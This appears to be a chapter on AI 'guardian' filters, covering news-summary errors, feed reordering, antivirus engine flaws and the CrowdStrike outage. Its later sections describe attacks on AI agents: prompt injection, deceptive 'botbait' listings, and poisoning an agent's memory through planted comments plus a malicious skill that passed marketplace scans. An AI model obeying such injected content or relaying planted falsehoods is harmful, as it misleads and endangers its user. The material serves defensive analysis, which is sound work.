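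Breaking news is harder to check because less information is available. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with the 2024 chatbot, which is called DebunkBot and now runs on Google's Gemini models. The experiments took place soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. The chatbot acknowledged when it lacked enough information to draw a conclusion, and the researchers report that it could still counter conspiracy theories as they emerged.

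They also suggest that one such conversation may make people less receptive to theories about later events. The results for news headlines and images in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) were less hopeful. Conversations with the chatbot lowered people's belief in the false items they discussed, but didn't give them a lasting ability to recognize new ones, so they would need the chatbot again for those.

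## News summaries and reordered feeds

A filtering guardian, unlike one that argues with its user, may show her only its own version of a message. Many people already use simple filters like this, though they probably wouldn't call them guardians. These filters shorten news alerts, decide which posts people see first, or answer a question so that they don't have to open an article.

### Apple's notification summaries

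In 2024 Apple gave its newest iPhones a feature that condenses several notifications from one app into a short message. In December, the week the feature reached Britain, some users received a message under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The message's items about Syria and South Korea were accurate, according to BBC News in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

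Another summary apparently turned a New York Times report about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". Another declared Luke Littler the winner of the World Darts Championship hours before the final began, as City AM reported in *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines*.

The BBC complained in December. Apple responded in January by promising an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary, but critics said this didn't go far enough. In mid-January, after an error involving a Washington Post alert, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. It kept them for other apps, but italicized them and warned users who switched the feature on that it could make mistakes.

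Apple brought back the news summaries in a July 2025 test version of iOS 26. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), users choose which categories of app to summarize, the summaries appear in italics with the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and anyone can report a bad one. The news category also has a red warning, which AppleInsider quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Apple later restored the feature for everyone with a compatible device.

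These changes mostly fix the attribution. In Apple's first design, the guardian's summaries appeared next to the publisher's logo, with only a small icon to mark them as summaries, so they looked like the publisher's own words. A trusted path prevents the reverse, in which other software imitates the trusted system. The reader can now see from the label who wrote the line, but not whether it is right. If she follows the advice to verify it, she has to read the original headline as well, so the summary saves her no time.

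### Assistants' answers about the news

Chatbots summarize news on a larger scale. A survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that one in five Britons now use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026).

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is the largest test of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real questions from audiences. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact or added opinions of its own.

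They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants.

The 20% for accuracy is closer than the 45% to the share of answers that would give a reader a false belief, because an answer can be true and still cite the wrong page. The journalists had a stake in the result, since they were rating products that compete with their employers for readers, and they had asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. But some failures are hard to dispute. When asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as a serious source, added words to a quotation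 from it, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

The assistants had the most trouble with questions where readers most need help. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yet the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. A guardian that can't reliably summarize a developing story should be able to say so and show the articles instead.

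In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. The newer answers date from the middle of 2025, and today's models are considerably better at many tasks, but later tests still found problems. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results. By August 2026, Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, was describing chatbots that can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly legitimize conspiracy theories. If accuracy is improving faster than judgement, fact-checking will be unable to catch a growing share of the remaining errors.

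### Why readers miss the errors

The Mangione headline gave readers no reason to open the original, because it was fluent and appeared under a name they trusted, beside accurate items. Just over a third of British adults say they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately, according to BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

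Clicking through to the source doesn't always help either. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, got his news from seven chatbots for a month and asked them to cite a specific article for each story. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 links led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary.

Users who rarely open the original articles will think a summarizer is more accurate than it is, because they miss most of its mistakes. Suppose a user gets 40 summaries a day, one in 100 is wrong, and she opens one original in 20. After 50 days she has read 2,000 summaries, 20 of them wrong, and has probably caught one. She might reasonably conclude that the software is wrong once in 2,000 times, when the true rate is twenty times higher. This is a reason for caution about the 9to5Mac article *iOS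 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, whose reviewer used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week but couldn't recall any after the news summaries returned. Apple's models may well have improved, but if they stopped making absurd mistakes first, the remaining mistakes are the ones he was least likely to notice.

Some biases show up only across many summaries, so a reader can miss them even after checking every original. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model that writes Apple's summaries on 200 invented news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was white, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian, though each summary could be accurate by itself. The researchers also gave the model 900 ambiguous social scenarios, and in 15% of them it made a connection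 that the text didn't support. A smaller Google model did this in 6%. The test messages were artificial and deliberately ambiguous, so the rates for real notifications may be lower.

Outsiders can run such tests on news because the originals are public. The BBC recognized the false headline because it knew what it had published. Only the sender and the user have the original of a private email, but the sender doesn't see the summary and the user may not read the email. Errors are even harder to detect when a filter hides things. Apple's "Reduce Interruptions" mode silences notifications that the software rates as less important, and a wrongly silenced alert leaves no false headline that someone could photograph as evidence.

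Readers who find an error in an AI summary may blame the news source instead of the assistant. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A bad guardian could thus make its user more suspicious of sources that were right. All of these failures happened without an attacker, but an attacker could cause more by hiding instructions in the page that the assistant summarizes.

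### Reordered feeds

A filter can change what people see by reordering posts, without altering or deleting a word. Suppose a woman's social media feed has 300 posts, 60 of them are hostile attacks on a political party, and she stops reading after 60 posts. In a random order, she sees about 12 attacks. If a program moves all the attacks to the bottom, she sees none. Adding or removing a single minus sign in that program could move them all to the top instead, and she would then see only attacks.

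Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of real X users in an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025. A browser extension identified posts that expressed hostility toward political opponents and moved them up or down the feed. People felt warmer toward the other party when they saw fewer such posts, and colder when they saw more. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Piccardi also worked on, mentions this kind of downranking among several attempts to make feeds less polarizing.

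Many people would welcome an extension that makes them less angry at their neighbours, but it works without readers learning what it moved, and a less neutral owner could use it just as easily. That owner could push down only the hostile posts from one party's supporters. Users would then see one polite party and one rude one, though every post would be genuine. As with the chatbots that argued for and against conspiracy theories, the result depends on an instruction that the user doesn't see.

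A browser extension can reorder only the posts that the platform has already sent, while the platform chooses from everything its users write. A guardian that reorders feeds this way therefore adds a second ranking to the platform's own, with far less control over what the user sees. This could still protect her if the guardian serves different interests from the platform, because it can push down posts that the platform promotes only to keep her scrolling.

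When a guardian reorders a feed, ordinary code can check part of its work, which is an advantage over summarizing. A short program could confirm that every post is still in the feed with its text unchanged, and could let the reader restore the platform's order with one tap. It couldn't check whether the guardian scored the posts fairly. To test that, an auditor would have to swap the party names in otherwise identical posts and see whether the posts' positions change.

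### Rewriting an article without marking the changes

Some proposals go further and change the text itself. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called BRIES, in which one language model looks for manipulative techniques in a text, such as appeals to fear, and another rewrites the text to remove them. The second model is instructed to correct the problems, keep all the same information, and respond with only the rewritten text, without explanations.

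The researchers present BRIES mainly as a tool for organizations that want to protect their own content and still have the original draft to compare. The problem arises if the same two models rewrite an article before its reader sees it. In the insurance email, they might replace "your policy ends tonight" with "your policy is due for renewal". That would be a good correction if the policy runs for another nine days, but if it does end tonight, the change would leave the recipient uninsured.

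The instructions are also hard to satisfy together, because readers learn something about a person from the unfair arguments he makes. If a politician tried to frighten his audience, a voter reading the speech wants to know that, and a rewritten version would make the politician seem more reasonable than he was.

Mistakes by the first model carry over into the rewrite. Volkova and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls when a model misses examples or raises false alarms. Several models scored below 0.20 on red herrings, attempts to shut down a conversation, and attacks on someone's reputation. The models did well on appeals to authority, but some of these appeals are legitimate, as when an article quotes a flood engineer on the state of a river wall. If the first model flags the quotation, the second may weaken the best evidence in the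 article. The texts were synthetic, and the researchers assessed the rewrites with automated measures of qualities such as emotion and moral language, so the results don't show how real readers would respond.

Silent rewriting also fits poorly with the theory BRIES draws on, William McGuire's 1964 inoculation theory. The theory holds that people become more resistant to persuasion when someone warns them of an attack and shows them a weakened form of it with a rebuttal. A reader who gets only the cleaned text receives neither the warning nor the rebuttal, so the theory gives no reason to expect her to be better prepared for the next manipulative article, which may reach her through a channel the guardian doesn't cover.

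To check such a guardian, she would need the original text and a way to confirm that it came from the publisher. She would also need every changed passage marked, with the name of the technique the model flagged there and a button to undo the change. A conventional comparison program can mark the changes without the language model, so the model can't hide an edit. Ordinary code could also reject a rewrite that alters a quotation, a number or a sentence that the first model didn't flag. This would shift some trust from the model to a program small enough to verify, but that program couldn't recognize when a permitted edit makes a warning sound less urgent.

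She could review a random sample of the edits instead of all of them. If one edit in ten is bad, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one bad edit. But a captured guardian's distortions would probably be rare and targeted. If it distorts one edit in 1,000, say only those about a particular insurer, the same sample has about a 2% chance of including one. She would do better to check the edits to articles about companies she is about to pay.

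### Choosing a filter

If nobody can show that one filter is trustworthy, users could at least choose among several. Researchers use the term middleware for software from independent groups that ranks or moderates posts, with each user picking the supplier. A civil rights group, a newspaper and a parents' association could each offer a filter. This makes capture harder, because a government or advertiser would have to influence many suppliers instead of one platform, and users can switch if they suspect theirs.

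A user can also combine filters by seeing every post that at least one of them would show. If two filters each wrongly hide 5% of honest posts and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of honest posts stay hidden. If both use the same underlying model, they may hide almost the same posts, which would keep the figure near 5%. Combining filters this way also lets more manipulation through. If each filter misses 20% of manipulative posts, again independently, the user sees 36% of them. She might therefore use this approach for news, where she most fears missing something, but require both filters to approve messages from strangers.

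The social network Bluesky is the first large test of middleware for feeds. Since 2023 it has let anyone publish a custom feed, a program that selects and orders posts, and any user can subscribe to it. The network now has more than 45 million users and over 100,000 custom feeds. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who make feeds and two developers of feed-making tools.

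Unpaid hobbyists make the feeds, and they often pay for their own servers. Some want to provide a useful service, such as a news feed, while others want to build a community around a hobby or a profession. They get little feedback, and Bluesky has more detailed data than they do on how users respond to posts. Few have the skills to build anything complicated, and most feeds just match keywords. Keyword matching can collect posts about gardening but can't detect manipulative ones. A volunteer who added a language model to do that would have to pay for it, and the feed makers disagree about whether to earn money beyond their costs. If advertisers paid instead, they would gain the kind of influence that middleware is supposed to prevent.

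The feeds are also less independent than their number suggests. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research which found that one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. One of the two tool developers they interviewed was the only programmer behind one of the most widely used tools. Users could choose among tens of thousands of feeds, but a fault or hostile change in SkyFeed could have affected most of those feeds at once.

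A user could describe the feed she wants and have a language model build it, instead of adopting a stranger's. Popowski and colleagues think people struggle with this because they don't foresee the decisions involved. Someone who asks for "important news" may not have considered whether she wants opinion pieces. The researchers therefore built an AI interviewer that asks what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and which qualities make a post welcome or unwelcome. The interviewer turns the answers into a written description, which another model uses to select and rank Bluesky posts.

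In an experiment, 400 people first wrote a description alone. Some then had the interview, while the rest revised their descriptions alone with similar guidance. After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first attempt, 29% preferred the old one, and 23% had no preference. Preferences split almost evenly among those who revised alone, so the interview seems to help overall.

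The written description is useful for security as well as convenience. It gives the guardian the explicit policy that a trusted computing base needs, and keeps that policy separate from the model that applies it. The user can read the description, correct it and take it to another provider. She can also give it to two different models and look at the posts they disagree on. The interviewer still influences what she asks for somewhat, because it suggests options she hadn't considered, and a captured interviewer could leave some out.

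The experiment measured whether people liked their feeds, but people can like a feed that misleads them. Someone who enjoys being angry at the other party could ask for more of the posts that Piccardi's extension pushed down. Letting people choose their filters protects them better from a provider that works against their wishes than from a manipulator who has already shaped those wishes. To choose well, people also need evidence about how filters perform, which they can't get from their own feeds. Organizations such as AI Forensics would have to test competing filters on the same material and publish the results.

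## Antivirus engines and AI assistants attacked through what they read

News summaries and reordered feeds can mislead people without an attacker. But when a filter reads everything its user receives, an attacker can also send her a message written to attack the filter. Antivirus software had this problem long before AI assistants. A scanner has to open a file to find out whether it is dangerous, and several leading products opened files with higher privileges on the computer than the user had.

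### Emails that nobody had to open

Ormandy (2016), a member of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, described several serious flaws in the engine that Symantec used in all its antivirus products. According to Fortune (2016), the flaws left 17 business products and eight consumer and small-business products open to attack, and millions of people relied on those products.

One flaw was in Symantec's code for unpacking compressed programs. Compression changes a program's bytes, so a scanner has to undo it before it can recognize a virus. A compressed program includes the sizes of its parts. Symantec's code used one of these numbers to reserve memory and another to decide how much data to copy there. If an attacker made the second number larger than the first, the copy ran past the reserved space and overwrote whatever came next. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can often use to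 run their own code. On Windows, the unpacker ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code has almost unlimited power.

Symantec's software intercepted everything the computer read or wrote, so it scanned attachments as soon as they arrived, and the attack worked even if the victim never opened the file or the email. Ormandy warned that an attacker could use such a flaw to build a worm, which spreads from computer to computer by itself, and could easily take over all of a company's machines.

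Another flaw affected only a more aggressive scan that didn't normally run. But by default, the engine switched to that scan if a file looked suspicious enough, so Ormandy copied a suspicious feature into his test file to trigger it. A guardian assistant could have the same weakness if it responds to a suspicious email by following the links and reading the attachments. The sender could then get it to read more of his material by making the email look more suspicious.

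Symantec had also built part of its engine from free software that it hadn't updated for at least seven years, even though dozens of flaws in that software were publicly known. The company fixed the flaws quickly once it knew about them, but administrators had to update some products by hand.

Less than a year later, Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a similar flaw in the engine behind Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. The engine contained an interpreter for JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and used it on anything that looked like JavaScript. According to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017), the interpreter ran with the privileges of the SYSTEM account, which has full control of a Windows computer, with nothing to contain it if it failed.

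Accounts differ slightly on what the victim had to do. CERT-EU, which protects the computers of the European Union's institutions, warned that she didn't need to read the email or open its attachment. In its advisory, Microsoft (2017) mentions files that the engine scans when someone opens them, but also confirms that real-time protection scanned files automatically and that viewing a malicious website could be enough.

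Microsoft released a patch two days after the discovery, and Windows normally installed it within another 48 hours. Microsoft knew of no attacks using the flaw. A fast update channel helps in an emergency, but it can also spread a faulty update, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024. People were probably still safer with antivirus software than without it, since it stops ordinary viruses. But each file format a scanner can read gives attackers another place to look for flaws.

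### Putting the scanner in a sandbox

Ormandy recommended that antivirus companies run such code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can do only a few permitted things. An attacker who takes over a program there still has to break out of the sandbox to reach the rest of the computer.

In October 2018 Microsoft announced that Windows Defender could run in a sandbox, and claimed that no other complete antivirus product could. Its engineers had split the program into one part that keeps high privileges and intercepts files, and another that has very few privileges and does the riskiest work, such as opening files from strangers. The low-privilege part can request the pieces of a file it needs, but it can't start a scan or change the data that describes known viruses. The privileged part still repairs infected files, because a hijacked scanner could damage a file while appearing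 to clean it.

The split was difficult because a scanner often checks a file while the user waits for it to open, and every exchange between the two parts lengthens the wait. The engineers also had to make the scanning code work both inside and outside the sandbox so they could introduce the feature gradually.

It is unclear how many people use the sandbox. Microsoft first offered it to volunteers who test early versions of Windows and to anyone willing to change a setting. Its current documentation still explains how to change that setting but doesn't state whether the sandbox is on by default. When the sandbox is off, the privileged part opens the files itself, as it did in 2017.

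In March 2020 Ormandy reported that Avast's antivirus program also ran a JavaScript interpreter with high privileges and no sandbox. Avast first tried a simpler remedy and switched the interpreter off, according to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Prompts Avast to Disable Emulator Used by Antivirus*. Attackers could no longer exploit the interpreter, but the scanner also lost whatever the interpreter had helped it detect.

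Avast released a sandbox for its engine the same year. The security researcher the-deniss (2023) later reported a way to gain high privileges through that sandbox, and explained what an attacker could do by controlling the scanner inside it. Avast's privileged service presumably sends each file to the scanner and acts on its verdict, "virus" or "benign". An attacker who controls the scanner can influence its verdicts, and could eventually get the service to delete almost any file.

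A sandbox limits what a hijacked scanner can do directly, but not the harm done when other software acts on its wrong verdict. In antivirus software, a wrong verdict is usually less serious than losing control of the computer. But a guardian assistant exists to give verdicts, so an attacker who controls what it tells the user about the user's email may not need to control anything else.

### Instructions inside the content

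Prompt injection is possible because the software behind an assistant normally combines the user's request and the email into one text for a language model. Training teaches the model to treat some sentences as requests and others as material, but it can confuse the two. The attack resembles a buffer overflow, since a stranger's data ends up controlling the program. It is harder to fix, however, because no simple check separates a request from any other English sentence, whereas Symantec's programmers could have prevented the overflow by comparing two numbers before copying the data.

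An attacker who manipulates an assistant can use whatever powers it has, such as sending email or making payments. If the assistant has a long-term memory, the attacker can also influence later conversations. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) describes two recent experiments with such memory attacks. In one, a manipulated document or web page caused an assistant to store an invented fact about its user, which resurfaced later. In the other, instructions in a product description caused a shopping recommender to remember an advertising line and keep promoting the product.

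The natural defence is to search incoming content for instructions and remove them, which can work well against undisguised attacks. Seo and colleagues added an instruction in the style of the shopping attack to each of 7,000 social-media comments, and a language-model filter caught all of them.

### False information without instructions

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that an attacker can manipulate an assistant without giving it instructions. Suppose a user asks her assistant to buy a cheap airline ticket. A website could offer one for £100 and instruct the assistant to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. Or it could offer the ticket for £100 and promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise is false, she overpays in both cases, but the second offer contains no instruction for a filter to remove. If the promise is true, removing it would cost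 her £90. Branwen's claim that a model of one person would ignore strange commands doesn't solve this problem, because a cheap ticket is what she wants.

In early 2025, when resellers were asking as much as $9,000 for a scarce graphics card, people posted fake eBay listings to trap automated buyers. The listings warned human readers not to buy, so only bots were likely to fall for them. Schlichtkrull expects more of this "botbait" as AI agents spread, because people may have fewer scruples about cheating a machine, even though the money belongs to a person. He also cites a report by the security company Netcraft that language models were passing phishing links to their users.

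Schlichtkrull tested 19 models as research assistants. Each model received a document that a search had supposedly found, and decided whether to include it in a summary for the user. All 60 documents were deceptive, with ten each on charities, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 wrote the scenarios, and Schlichtkrull edited them to make them more plausible.

He then repeated the test, also showing the model a sentence that refuted the document, a critical description of the document's source, or both.

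| What the model saw besides the document | Deceptive documents passed on to the user (average of 19 models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% |
| A refutation | 39% |
| A warning about the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4, still relayed 62% of the documents without help. Fake charities were the hardest to resist, and all but one of the models relayed every one. Charity fraud is also hard to check in practice because donations peak right after a disaster, before anyone has had time to investigate who is collecting the money.

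Schlichtkrull supplied a correct refutation every time in this experiment, which is better help than a guardian could expect. He notes that the best automated fact-checking systems judge only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly. If a system refuted 65% of these documents and gave no useful help on the rest, the average model would still pass on about 56%.

The warnings about sources may also have worked partly because the models obeyed them. None of the documents were honest, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. An attacker who could show the model his own warnings might use them to discredit an honest competitor, much as a hostile warden could raise false alarms about a rival broker.

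These models are now old, but newer ones may have the same weakness. In the experiment by Robinson and colleagues, bad advice defeated models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8. In Schlichtkrull's tests, larger models weren't consistently harder to deceive than smaller ones from the same company.

### Social-media comments in an assistant's memory

A false claim can do more damage if the assistant remembers it. Seo and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its user's computer. OpenClaw keeps a file of notes and includes them in its instructions each time it starts work. In the experiment, it summarized popular social-media discussions for its user every day. It did this with a "skill", an add-on that describes how to perform a task and that anyone can publish.

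The attacker posts comments that express an ordinary opinion, such as that one brand is better than another, without addressing the agent. He also publishes the summarizing skill that the user installs. The skill produces a normal summary, but its rule for which comments the agent should remember favours the attacker's. Software that checks the comments and the skill separately finds no instruction in the comments and no opinion in the skill.

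Seo and colleagues built a private social network from Reddit discussions so that no real users would see the 7,000 comments they planted. The comments were about products, celebrity rumours, American policies and election candidates. The researchers then asked the agent for recommendations and opinions on those subjects, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer took the attacker's side. Five of the researchers checked 5,160 of these judgments and agreed with 94% of them.

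On average across six cheaper models, 98% of answers took the attacker's side, compared with 18% when the agent's memory was clean. With GPT-5.5, the share rose from 42% to 91%. The filter that had caught all 7,000 comments with instructions flagged only seven of the comments without them. The attacker's skill passed scans for malicious behaviour by eight programs, as well as the official check at ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills.

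The planted opinions also affected how the agent handled email. GPT-5.5 was fairly resistant when it summarized messages. On celebrity topics, for example, a third of its summaries leaned toward the planted opinion. It was much less resistant when it drafted emails for the user. If she had expressed no opinion, at least 93% of the drafts leaned toward the planted one, and if she had expressed the opposite opinion, at least 87% of the drafts weakened hers. She might then send the attacker's view to her colleagues under her own name.

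However, these results depend heavily on the skill. When the researchers removed its rules about what to remember and how to record it, only 3% to 22% of one model's answers supported the attacker's position, depending on the subject. On three of the four subjects, this was a lower rate than with a clean memory, so the comments alone had no visible success. The attacker needs the user to install his software, which then becomes part of her trusted computing base. Getting her to install it is harder than posting comments, though the marketplace's approval would make it easier.

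Ordinary comments may still have some influence. In a smaller test, the agent summarized 120 real Reddit discussions and stored the summaries in memory. The share of its answers that leaned toward a particular side rose from 45% to 55%, although the effect varied between subjects. When the agent stored only the comments on that side, the share rose to 73%. Selective memory can therefore bias an assistant even if every comment is genuine, and a provider could write a one-sided rule for what to store as easily as an outsider could.

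Prior knowledge of a subject gave some protection. When the researchers planted support for 200 well-known conspiracy theories about historical events, such as Hitler's death, 28% of the answers endorsed the theories. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, 63% did. An assistant is therefore probably easier to mislead about a local insurance company than about Hitler, and the user is less likely to notice.

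### Persuasion and unrelated tasks

Persuading an assistant about one subject might also change its work on other subjects. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested this with small language models. A second model argued an agent out of its position on a controversial issue, such as whether governments should regulate online privacy. The agent then did an unrelated programming or web research task.

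After a persuasive conversation, the agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more websites than after a neutral one. When they wrote programs, they worked faster and made larger revisions. But agents that had a persuasive conversation behaved much like agents that had no conversation, so the neutral conversation may have caused much of the difference. The change in web research appeared whether or not the agent had changed its position, and the most easily persuaded models didn't reliably change their behaviour more.

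In another test, Jeong and colleagues skipped the conversation and assigned the agent a position just before the task. Agents assigned belief in the claim averaged 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 for those assigned disbelief. So the text in an agent's context can affect how much it searches for evidence, even on another subject. But this is weak evidence that persuasion has lasting effects. The researchers mostly used GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, and fewer searches don't necessarily produce a worse report. For a guardian's user, false information about the subject of her question is the more pressing danger.

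### Separating reading from acting

Designers can protect an assistant's actions much as Microsoft protected its scanner. They divide the work between two models. One plans the steps from the user's request but never reads the email. The other reads the email but has no tools, and it must answer in a fixed format.

Suppose the insurance customer asks her assistant to put the end of her policy in her calendar. It could work like this:

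1. The planning model decides that it needs a date from the insurer's latest email, and that the date should go in the calendar.
2. The reading model reads the email and returns a date.
3. Ordinary code checks that the answer is a date and copies it into the calendar.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all her mail, it has no effect, because the reading model can't send mail and the instruction never reaches the planning model. This protects her even if the attacker controls the reading model completely.

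But the email could still supply a false date. The insurer wrote that her policy "ends tonight", and this would now appear in her calendar among her own appointments. Attacks of this kind are the main ones a guardian faces, but Schlichtkrull points out that Debenedetti and colleagues, who proposed a defence against prompt injection in 2025, treat attacks with "no consequences on the data flow" as outside the scope of such defences.

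Limiting the reading model to a fixed form protects the user's beliefs a little. If the model may return only a date, a price and the sender's request, it cannot pass on a sales pitch or an invented story about her neighbours. A tighter form lets an attacker say less, but the user also never sees whatever the form leaves out, such as a new clause that excludes flood damage.

### Checking claims

Comparing a claim with other sources protects beliefs more directly. It works best when the user already has a source that the sender can't change. In this example, her contract shows that the policy runs for another nine days. Ordinary code could compare the two dates and show her both. The check also protects her actions, since she is less likely to renew in a hurry.

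Most claims are harder to check. The guardian has to search the web, and an attacker can publish false evidence there in advance or design claims that fact-checking systems tend to misjudge. Every search also takes time and costs money. Schlichtkrull therefore proposes that agents first decide which claims are worth checking, as human fact-checkers do. An attacker would then try to make a false claim look too minor to check.

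Checking also exposes the guardian to more hostile text, because each page it consults may contain instructions. Like Symantec's engine, it would respond to a suspicious item by running its most complicated machinery on material an attacker may have prepared. The model that does the checking should therefore have no more powers than the one that reads the email. A hostile page then couldn't make the checking model send her mail, but it could still make a false claim look true.

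It may be easier to check who is making a claim than whether the claim is true. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, warnings about the source worked better than refutations, and the US Federal Trade Commission advises donors to find out who is behind a charity campaign. A guardian could check the source even when a claim is too new for anyone to have refuted it. But many manipulative messages come from real companies, and one from the customer's insurer would pass this check.

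### Clearing and filtering memory

Clearing an assistant's memory protects its actions and the user's beliefs from what the assistant read earlier, but not from the email it is reading now. It also can't change what the user already believes. Microsoft similarly planned to shut down and restart its sandboxed scanner more often, so that an attacker who got in couldn't stay for long.

A guardian loses more than a scanner does when it is reset. It may forget that a broker lied to its user last year, which she would want it to remember. The reset might also fix the problem only temporarily. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, the skill could write the attacker's comments back into memory the next day unless the user had removed the skill.

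Seo and colleagues suggest filtering the memory instead. They had GPT-4.1 check each note before the agent could use it and reject notes biased enough to influence a decision. The filter caught 82.1% of the planted notes and wrongly rejected 5.6% of harmless ones. Those false alarms do little damage because the user can still read the original comment.

But the filter caught only 69% of the planted advertisements. The attacker had written ten comments for each brand, so about three would remain, and the researchers didn't test how much bias those would cause. They also measured false alarms only on neutral comments. A filter that rejects one-sided notes would probably also reject a friend's strong, well-founded warning about a broker.

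If an assistant instead recorded the source of each note, as Schneier's data store would, the user could delete everything one skill had stored and keep the rest. But she would first need a reason to suspect the skill, and eight scanners and the marketplace had not given her one.

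## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

An update can break protective software for all its users at once, without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its protection software for organizations, and the computers crashed. The update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The crashes still disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks, because many organizations that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

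### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each machine to watch for behaviour typical of attacks. CrowdStrike describes this behaviour in rules, which it sends out in small files so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed Windows.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for rules about named pipes, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. The template had 21 fields that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the early rules and CrowdStrike's automated tests all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one.

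On 19 July, one of two new rules required a particular value in the 21st field. The failure then went like this:

1. A checking program compared the rule with the template's definition before release. The definition listed 21 fields, so the rule passed.
2. Sensors downloaded the file and applied the rule the next time Windows notified them of this kind of activity.
3. The sensor looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20, and read whatever was in memory just past the end of the list.
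4. It used what it found there as a memory address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirmed this from crash reports. The sensor's code checked that the address wasn't empty, but a meaningless address passes that test. Unlike the flaws Ormandy found in Symantec's scanner, this one couldn't be used by an attacker, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub*. But the missing safeguard was just as simple. The code should have compared the field's number with the list's length, and CrowdStrike added that check within a week.

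### Why the sensor ran in the kernel

When an ordinary program reads an invalid memory address, Windows can close the program and keep running. Part of CrowdStrike's sensor was a driver in the kernel, where the same mistake crashes the whole machine.

Microsoft gives several reasons why security companies accept this risk. A kernel driver can observe files and programs across the whole system and block them. It can load before malicious software that starts with the computer. It may also handle heavy network traffic faster, and it is harder to disable, even for an attacker with administrator rights.

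Most of these reasons correspond to the first two requirements on a reference monitor, that it is always invoked and that nobody can tamper with it. CrowdStrike's driver did worse on the third, that it is small enough to verify, because it interpreted files that changed often, and each new file could make it do something its testers had never seen. Microsoft recommends keeping only a minimal sensor in the kernel, to collect data and enforce decisions, and reading the files in an ordinary program that can restart after a crash. Microsoft split its own Defender scanner in a similar way in 2018.

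### Why everyone got the file at once

CrowdStrike released each new version of its sensor code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The rule files skipped these stages because CrowdStrike wanted to respond to attackers quickly. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the July rules because the template had passed a test in March, the company trusted its checking program, and four earlier rules had worked. But none of those rules used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work.

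CrowdStrike stressed that the file was configuration data and not code. This was technically correct but made no difference to customers, because organizations that had deliberately stayed a version behind received the file at the same time as everyone else. Their machines were vulnerable if they ran the February version or any later one.

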